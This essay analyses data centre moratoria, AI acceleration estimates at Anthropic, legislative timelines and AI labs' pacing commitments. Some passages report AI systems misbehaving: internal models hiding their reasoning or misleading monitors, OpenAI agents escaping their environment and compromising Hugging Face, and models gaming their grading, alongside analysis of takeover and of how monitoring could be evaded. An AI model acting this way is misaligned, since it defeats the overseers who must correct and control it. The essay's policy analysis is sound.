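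After the midterms, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a national moratorium on data centres, in a post listing priorities for the last six weeks of the Republican majority. A spokesperson said Hawley wanted the moratorium to last until Congress guaranteed that data centres would not raise electricity rates, according to a Washington Examiner story reprinted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) notes that he had already cosponsored a bill requiring data centres to have their own source of power. Congress could meet Hawley's condition without passing any new rule on AI models.

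Planetizen reported that by 23 November, leading House Democrats were also urging a national moratorium. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asked for something closer to capability restraint, writing that the party's first-day agenda should include "a pause on advanced AI development" (Gioino, 2026, *Voters want relief from rising power bills*).

None of these proposals would easily become law. Data Center Watch found that 57 winners of House races supported a ban or moratorium at some level of government, but a majority requires 218 votes. Only four winners of Senate races did, although the count excluded senators who were not up for election. President Trump, who strongly supports data centres, could veto any bill that passed.

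### Where the computing could go

A construction halt leaves existing data centres running. Companies can move chips from serving customers to research, as Leicht warned, and they can replace old chips with better ones. They could also convert other data centres to AI, which accounted for only about a quarter of data centre workloads in 2025, according to Asterisk's essay. But many older buildings lack the power and cooling that AI chips need.

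Developers can also move a project a short distance. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives the example of a project that met resistance in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line to Mississippi. Memphis residents still breathed the same air but had less say over the project. The institute treats such moves as a reason for a national moratorium, since a company cannot avoid a federal law by moving to another state.

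After the midterms, Politico expected something similar on a larger scale. Mathis quotes its view that the results were "unlikely" to halt the spread of data centres but could make them more expensive, and that large companies might move to states with fewer restrictions. Higher costs could slow construction a little even if every blocked project were built elsewhere, because the same budget would buy fewer chips.

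A national moratorium could send construction abroad. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of concerns about energy and land, while building continued elsewhere in the region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Asterisk's essay cites this as evidence that an American moratorium would also move data centres abroad.

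Singapore is a weak guide to what would happen if the United States stopped building. It is small enough that its neighbours could host the projects it turned away, but America's expected growth would be much harder to move abroad. The same essay cites a forecast that data centre capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 GW in five years. That 2.3 GW increase is only 6% of what SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2027 alone. Gulf countries would surely build faster if American companies had nowhere else to go, but they would need time to supply the power. The bill's ban on chip exports could also slow them.

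Moving data centres abroad could undermine a long moratorium more than a short one. An effective federal halt might reduce the world's supply of new computing power for the first year or two. After that, more of the supply would be in countries where American regulators could not inspect it.

### What a hardware freeze would do

At most, stopping construction could freeze the total amount of computing hardware, but better algorithms would still let the same chips do more. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, fixed hardware could do about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much after a year. Genewein and colleagues' newer figure is similar, a threefold gain each year.

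The trends that Genewein and colleagues used imply that, in normal conditions, hardware multiplies by 3.75 each year and effective compute by about ten. With hardware frozen, algorithms alone would need 8 × log₂(10), or about 27 months, for the same tenfold gain. A perfect freeze would therefore stretch one year of normal progress to a little more than two. That is a substantial slowdown, but AI would keep improving throughout.

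The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve:

| Time for the computing power needed to halve | Gain from fixed hardware after a year | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 13 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 53 months |

A freeze would barely slow progress compared with the recent past if AI systems doubled the speed of algorithmic research, but it would slow progress sharply if a shortage of chips halved the speed of that research.

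A rival with a tenth of the leader's hardware needs the same tenfold gain, and so the same 27 months, to catch a leader that has stopped all frontier development. A data centre moratorium, by contrast, would stop the leader from adding hardware but not from improving its algorithms. If both sides' algorithms improve equally fast, the rival can catch up only by adding hardware.

| What the leader stops | Rival's hardware stays fixed | Rival's hardware grows 3.75-fold a year |
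|---|---|---|
| All frontier development | 27 months | 12 months |
| Only the growth of its hardware | Never | 21 months |

These figures assume that algorithms improve at the eight-month rate. A rival whose hardware only doubled each year would need about 40 months to catch a leader who had frozen its hardware. Chinese companies' hardware might grow that slowly if export controls kept advanced chips scarce. A rival could catch up sooner by stealing the leader's algorithms.

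A real moratorium on construction would be weaker than a hardware freeze, at least at first, because projects already under way could still open and companies could install newer chips in existing buildings. The federal bill might prevent some of this, since the AI Now Institute says it would stop updates as well as new construction. The slowdown in the table would begin only when these sources of growth ran out.

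### How scarce chips slow research

Freezing hardware would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, so they repeat promising experiments on larger models. If each large test uses 1% of a company's chips for a day, the company can run 100 such tests a day, whether the ideas come from ten people or from 10,000 AI systems, though more researchers can help to choose better experiments.

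AI systems that do research also need chips to run, and the more chips a company uses to run them, the fewer it has left for their experiments. A hardware freeze would therefore limit both the number of these systems and the experiments they could carry out, which could be especially important during a takeoff driven by automated research.

The eight-month estimate comes from a period when computing power was growing quickly and researchers could run more and larger experiments every year. It may therefore overstate how fast progress would be with a fixed supply. But better algorithms reduce the computing power some experiments need, which partly offsets the shortage. Chan and colleagues found too little evidence to say how strong the bottleneck would be.

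This possible bottleneck is the best technical reason to think that limits on data centres could help. Hardware accounts for more than half of the usual doublings of effective compute, and it may support much of the rest. Large data centres are visible and take a long time to build, so governments can restrict them more easily than ideas. A freeze on building also creates less overhang than a ban on training.

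Opposition in 2026 has not come close to producing such a freeze. A delay of 2.3 GW has little effect on an industry that expects to add 38 GW in a year. If Texas and several other large states stopped new projects for two or three years, the effect would be much greater, but most of it would come after mid-2028.

### Whether moratoria tie safety to one party

Asterisk's essay also warns that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety look like a left-wing cause. Republicans might then associate later bills on testing or licensing with Sanders, union labour and opposition to economic growth, and so reject them. Such bills will probably need Republican votes.

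Support for moratoria differs by party. According to Data Center Watch, 23% of Democrats who won seats in Congress favoured a ban or moratorium, compared with 3% of Republicans. Among the winning governors it examined, half of the Democrats did, but only one Republican, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire.

Yet Republicans have also moved towards restrictions when voters demanded them. *The GOP'S Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026) described several reversals in August. Abbott paused new data centres less than a year after calling Texas the "epicenter of AI development". Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a one-year moratorium after supporting construction. In Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate for governor took a tougher position than the Democratic incumbent. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley accepted a moratorium after his Republican opponent attacked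 him over data centres.

Hawley's call is further evidence that a moratorium can draw support from both parties. It is weaker evidence of support for AI safety measures, because his condition concerns electricity rates. Republicans who agree with Hawley could vote to stop data centres in 2027, accept a guarantee on household bills, and still oppose limits on training.

One reader of the Asterisk essay saw the mixture of demands as an advantage. People who join a campaign because of water or jobs may take the dangers of advanced AI more seriously if its leaders have listened to their concerns. The reader thought the bill could unite opponents of data centres with people worried about AI safety, and that its next version could contain better safety rules. A Republican cosponsor for a rule on testing or training frontier models would be much stronger evidence that this approach was working than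 another Republican call to protect electricity customers.

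## Whether politics can move as fast as AI development

Even if every US state had stopped approving data centres at the start of 2027, the supply of new computing power would hardly shrink before mid-2028. Whether that is soon enough depends on how far AI has advanced by then. In November 2026 an outside group published a detailed estimate of how fast one leading company is progressing, and the estimate was higher than several researchers had expected.

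### The pace inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The resulting study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are ones that a computer program or a language model can grade.

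On the main measure, an index that combines results from many benchmarks, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

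METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the team ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

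Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR states that the removed material included most of the evidence behind the main conclusions, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but the removal means voters and most legislators have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capability research and safety research. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a slower pace at Anthropic would produce more safety work.

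### What a doubling implies

For overall progress to go twice as fast, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, because algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed if hardware grows no faster than before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

In Genewein and colleagues' figures, for example, effective compute normally grows 11.25-fold a year, with hardware contributing a factor of 3.75 and algorithms a factor of three. Fitting two years of progress into one would multiply effective compute by 11.25², or about 127. Hardware would still contribute only a factor of 3.75, so algorithms would have to become about 34 times as efficient that year, an improvement that would normally take 3.2 years.

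If researchers' work and experiments on chips contribute equally to algorithmic progress, and companies get no extra chips, researchers have to work about ten (3.2²) times as fast for algorithms to improve 3.2 times as fast. Under Cotra's own assumptions, they have to work four to nine times as fast at the start of the acceleration. That figure then has to keep rising because researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner, and Cotra puts it at very roughly ten today. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, which METR would not find surprising, the same calculation implies that researchers have to work a little under three times as fast.

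Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. That fits Cotra's figure, but such estimates are unreliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for drawing conclusions from a small staff survey, partly because earlier research had shown that people make such estimates badly.

Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. It assumes that each gain in speed brings the next one sooner, and Cotra calls it naive. The public evidence of acceleration covers only one year at one company.

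### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for progress to become twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, largely because of automation. Anthropic only has to expect this speedup, not observe it. On 10 November, in its share sale documents, Anthropic announced it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

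Anthropic has been late to notice its own acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the share documents. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before. Benchmark scores measure finished models, so they lag behind the research that produced those models.

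The public found out even later. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its work by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company conceded in the private version of the same report that the true factor might be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one indicator from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. If Anthropic had crossed it by then, the company took almost four months to announce it, which at the doubled pace equals nearly eight months of ordinary progress.

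### Models the public cannot see

People protest against AI they have used, job losses they have suffered and buildings they can see. They have little to react to when a company keeps a model internal, even if the company is using it to build something more dangerous.

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than any they have released. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates and said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it.

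The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their claims about control. Their claims about ability have better support, since an unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Companies also use unreleased models in their own work. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described one that Anthropic used heavily for coding and generating data but did not plan to release.

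Secrecy also hides the speed of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Someone who followed only released models could reasonably conclude that, apart from one jump with Mythos, the pace had not changed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even released models are becoming harder to assess.

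If a company uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it, and takeoff lasts 18 months, a third of the takeoff is over before the public sees the first model developed during it. If the company stops releasing its best models, the public may never see them. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Slower releases could therefore look like restraint while research continued at full speed.

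Officials can learn more than voters can. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, which members could read without giving it to Anthropic's competitors. But someone in Congress has to want the evidence first, and in February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that warnings from inside AI companies hardly registered in the White House or Congress.

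### From complaint to enforced rule

OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves warned that AI is advancing faster than regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* noted that they did so in the same two weeks that both released their most powerful models yet. Three attempts at legislation suggest how large the gap is.

American opinion turned against data centres between March 2025 and April 2026, and Congress received a proposal quickly. In March 2026, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a federal bill to halt data centre construction, but it had not passed by December. All unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again. President Trump could veto a new version until he leaves office on 20 January 2029, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Without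 his agreement or that majority, a halt could not become law until almost three years after the first bill was introduced.

California's frontier-safety law took somewhat less time. The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause in March 2023. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. The legislature passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Wiener introduced a milder bill in January 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. It took effect on 1 January 2026, which was 23 months after the first bill was introduced and 33 months after the letter.

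The veto delayed legislation and led to a weaker law. The law requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it does not limit training. It partly addresses the problem of hidden models by requiring the largest developers to send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for internally used models to a state office, though the public has no right to see those summaries.

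The European Union took longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal and nearly four years after ChatGPT's release.

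Other parts of the Act will take longer still. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. Companies had complained about the burden, and the technical standards were not ready.

Governors have acted faster than any of these legislatures. Hochul's moratorium in New York and Abbott's pause in Texas needed no vote because both governors used existing powers over permits and electricity. But a company that trains a model on chips it already owns doesn't need a comparable permit from a governor.

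### Laws passed within days

Legislatures can move far faster in an emergency. In March 1933, during a wave of bank failures, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States two days after taking office. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act three days later, on the day it received the bill. Banks began to reopen the following week, once officials had judged them sound.

This was a national halt with a safety check before restarting, which is close to what some advocates want for AI. It was possible partly because everyone could see the bank failures and nobody doubted that they were serious. The legal work was also well advanced, since Roosevelt based the closure on a 1917 law and officials of the outgoing administration had already drafted much of the new law. Examiners had inspected banks for years and could quickly tell which ones were sound. By contrast, METR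 spent eleven weeks inside one AI company, and its estimate of how fast the company was moving still covered a wide range.

More recent cases are similar. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the final bill went from introduction to signature in three days. Many of its provisions extended existing powers, and the Justice Department had wanted some of them for years. New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons 26 days after a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. It was clear what to ban, and almost no one in parliament opposed the government. Even so, owners had until December to hand in their weapons.

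An AI emergency might meet few of these conditions. People might disagree about who was to blame, as Futerman warned. A ban on dangerous training also needs a definition of such training and inspectors who can recognise it. If officials prepared both in advance, the only remaining step in an emergency would be to win enough votes for the ban.

### Both clocks on one calendar

If Anthropic's doubled pace continues without speeding up further and other companies match it, AI would advance as much by the November 2028 presidential election as it used to in almost four years. The table shows that pace alongside the political calendar and several forecasts. In one forecast, quoted by Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year.

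| Date | Event | Progress since December 2026, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The new Congress meets and unfinished bills expire | 0.2 |
| November 2027 | Superintelligence, by Cotra's simplest extrapolation | 1.8 |
| December 2027 | Near-full automation of research at Anthropic, by Todd's extrapolation; postponed date for most of the EU's high-risk rules | 2 |
| June 2028 | End of an 18-month takeoff that began in December 2026 | 3 |
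| November 2028 | US presidential election | 3.8 |
| December 2028 | A law first proposed in January 2027 takes effect, at California's pace | 4 |
| January 2029 | The next president takes office | 4.2 |
| June 2029 | End of an 18-month takeoff that began in December 2027 | 5 |
| 2030 | Superintelligence without intervention, in *AI 2040* | 6 to 8 |
| April 2031 | Rules for general-purpose models from a law first proposed in January 2027 begin, at the EU's pace | 8.7 |

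If takeoff began in December 2026, it would be over before the 2028 presidential election. If it began a year later, a law that moved at California's pace would arrive about six months before takeoff ended, and the new president would take office five months before the end. In the *AI 2040* forecast, a law that moved at California's pace would have at least a year to work, but one that moved at the EU's pace would still arrive too late.

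An emergency law could pass at any point on this calendar, depending on when something went wrong. Politics can also influence companies before any law takes effect. Presidential candidates will probably state their positions on AI during 2027, and companies that expect strict rules may change their plans early, as OpenAI did when it made promises to local communities after the midterms. Those promises did not slow its research, however. A developer that expects a ban in 2029 might instead rush to finish training before the ban begins.

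### Losing the ability to restrain AI

A late law might still help if governments could make up for lost time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how they could lose that ability, even if they came to agree that AI was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt. The paper starts from a plan in which countries ban training above a computing limit, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and inspect one another.

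The plan depends on finding the chips, which is feasible while most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres. Smuggling, secret stockpiles, sales to many small buyers or moving construction to countries that refuse inspections could put enough chips out of inspectors' reach.

Better algorithms would undermine the plan even if the chips stayed where they were, because developers would need fewer of them. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and that inspectors cannot reliably find groups of fewer than 1,000. Developers could train the model on a hidden group after about four years at the slow rate, or about 13 months at the fast rate.

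A dangerous model is harder to restrict once somebody has trained it. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Its code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) fit on a portable drive, at about a terabyte, and training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if the developer deleted every copy, it could be unable to prove this to a rival country. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that can do enough AI research to produce a more dangerous successor.

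The last group of problems is political. Once hospitals, armies and businesses depend on AI, restraint becomes more costly and less popular, and AI companies have more money for lobbying. Barnett rates how easily governments could reverse each development:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less computing; the creation or release of a dangerous model; the release of AI that can survive and copy itself without human help |
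| Difficult | Untracked chips; more chipmakers; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a world with more rival powers |
| Reversible | Ways to cheat chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; countries' refusal of inspections; unwillingness to punish violations |

The ratings are judgments, and the paper is not entirely consistent about them. It rates the spread of chips as difficult to reverse, but elsewhere suggests that wide spread might be effectively irreversible. People can generally undo political choices more easily than discoveries, since a new government can accept inspections that the last one refused but cannot make researchers forget how to train a model cheaply.

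Backlash could help with some of the political problems, since anger over lost jobs may offset people's attachment to AI and weaken the companies' influence. It would do much less about algorithms or models that already exist.

No one would see the point of no return coming. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. There is also no reliable test of whether a system could advance AI research by itself. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold is a mild example, in which people with access to the company's private data still disagreed months later about whether the company had crossed a line it had defined itself.

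Barnett therefore recommends acting early by tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated, developing ways to monitor data centres, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and starting talks with China. These steps would not slow AI by themselves, so Bostrom's worry that an early pause would use up public patience largely doesn't apply to them. But the paper gives no dates or probabilities, so it cannot show that the window will close before 2028 or even 2040. Few people in the fights over data centres are asking for chip tracking, so politicians could calm most of the anger without taking any of these steps.

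### If AI changes the world more slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but its effects to arrive more slowly. They argue that the speed of those effects will depend on people and organisations. A company with a better model still has to redesign jobs, retrain staff, satisfy regulators and work out who is responsible for mistakes. Voters would then have years to see what AI was doing and respond. The extra time would also help with two things Kapoor and colleagues call for, reforming institutions and doing more to make society resilient to AI's harms.

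They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's findings are compatible with this, because the doubling applies to tasks that a machine can grade. Progress on messier work may be slower.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also expected a long wait. In April and May 2026, the institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

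Those dates are less reassuring than they look, because the panel answered about six months before METR published its estimate and because the milestone requires AI to excel in every such occupation. AI could take over AI research, the work that would drive a fast takeoff, long before it became an outstanding judge or therapist. But experience also supports the panel's caution, since technologies that perform well in tests often take decades to change whole professions.

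Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, expects danger much sooner. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Training rewards models for high scores, and he worries that they are learning to game the grading instead of helping people. This danger could arise inside a company whose best model had never reached a customer, and in that case the slow adoption that Kapoor and colleagues describe would offer the least protection.

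The disagreement depends largely on whether AI can learn to do AI research unaided. Much of that research is easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a new training method improves results for a given amount of computing. It is harder to grade how well an AI chooses problems or notices that a good result is misleading. If AI remains poor at these tasks, the speed of human researchers will limit progress, and takeoff could stretch over many years. If AI masters them, the acceleration that METR measured could compound.

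Christiano's three years end in November 2029. A law proposed in January 2027 and passed at California's pace would have been in force for 11 months by then. If the superforecasters are right about 2047, Congress could take as long as the EU did to pass a law, find that it had made a mistake, and still have time to start again.

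## Calls from inside AI companies for a coordinated slowdown

AI companies can slow their own research much sooner than Congress can pass a law, but each risks falling behind if it slows alone. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies warned in a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that society might need more time, but that nobody had the tools to slow the whole field at once.

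The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to experts cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the companies wanted a neutral, government-backed system to check whether a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

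### Who signed

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that more than 1,200 people signed the statement within a day, and the programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

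In an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and probably include many non-researchers, so support among researchers may have been higher. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the launch list, includes 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total.

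The signatories disagreed about what should happen next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted stronger wording, objected that security measures would be useless once AI began seriously improving itself. Mowshowitz defended the vague wording because it allowed people with different views to sign. But people who agree on preparing for a slowdown could easily disagree when someone proposes to start one.

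Support was also uneven across companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rivals' talk about AI was full of doom. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

### OpenAI's partial pause

A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. On 18 August it announced that it had slowed part of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed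 on hold for longer.

OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The pause slowed one stage of training while much of the company's other research grew busier. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, and in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

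OpenAI did use some of the time for safety, which is what makes a pause worthwhile in Gan's model. It isolated risky experiments more strictly and gave alignment work priority in the move to the new, more secure systems. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's account how much safer this made its models.

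OpenAI's other reason for slowing down was Astra, an upcoming model that it thought might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that level. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause.

Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a more general warning, *An Alien Mind* (2026). He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

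In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was concentrating its research on AI that improves itself because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that this did not make faster research the right choice for the whole field, and he thought everyone might need to slow this work. OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models again that month, after another agent escaped from a training environment.

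### Requests and promises

On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). It called on every frontier AI company to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. The five included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI safety law. They thought AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act, but they did not want the framework to replace legislation. Their request has no legal force.

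On 12 September, Amodei made a more specific commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because, as Belrose had also objected, models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

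The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a company could decide that outside testing was not appropriate for a particular model. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

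Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments can ignore the appeal. Even if they met the deadline, the framework would be ready only in November 2027, when Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence.

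On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines a federal law that would require safety tests, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. As a first step towards that speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on stronger ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (2026) by the technology writer Michael Parekh, which cites Reuters.

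Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. If its researchers had to wait 14 days before using each one, they would lack the newest model about 16% of the time. A 60-day wait would raise this to two-thirds, and a 90-day wait would always keep them one model behind. Research would slow by a smaller proportion, because they could still use the previous model.

### A limit on capability

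Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies keep humanity in control by agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Under the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, companies could raise a limit as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing it.

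OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model might give it one in eight, for a perplexity of 8. Companies could agree, for example, not to train a model with a perplexity below 8 until they could reliably monitor models at that level. They would all have to test their models on the same text.

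*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had already published OpenAI's own perplexity results, although they helped competitors see where the company stood. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought perplexity was a better basis for a limit than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using computing power more efficiently.

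Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model has only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company at the limit could stop pretraining and still make its model more capable through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan expected the limit to encourage this.

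A limit based on perplexity alone might make models less safe by leading companies to do more training on very difficult goals. Pachocki warned in *An Alien Mind* that a model trained hard enough on such goals can learn to bend its apparently good principles to reach them.

Altman and Brockman suggested that the first limit depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, but they left the most important terms open. They did not say where to set the limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Kaplan's reply did not commit Anthropic to a limit either.

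### What prompted the calls

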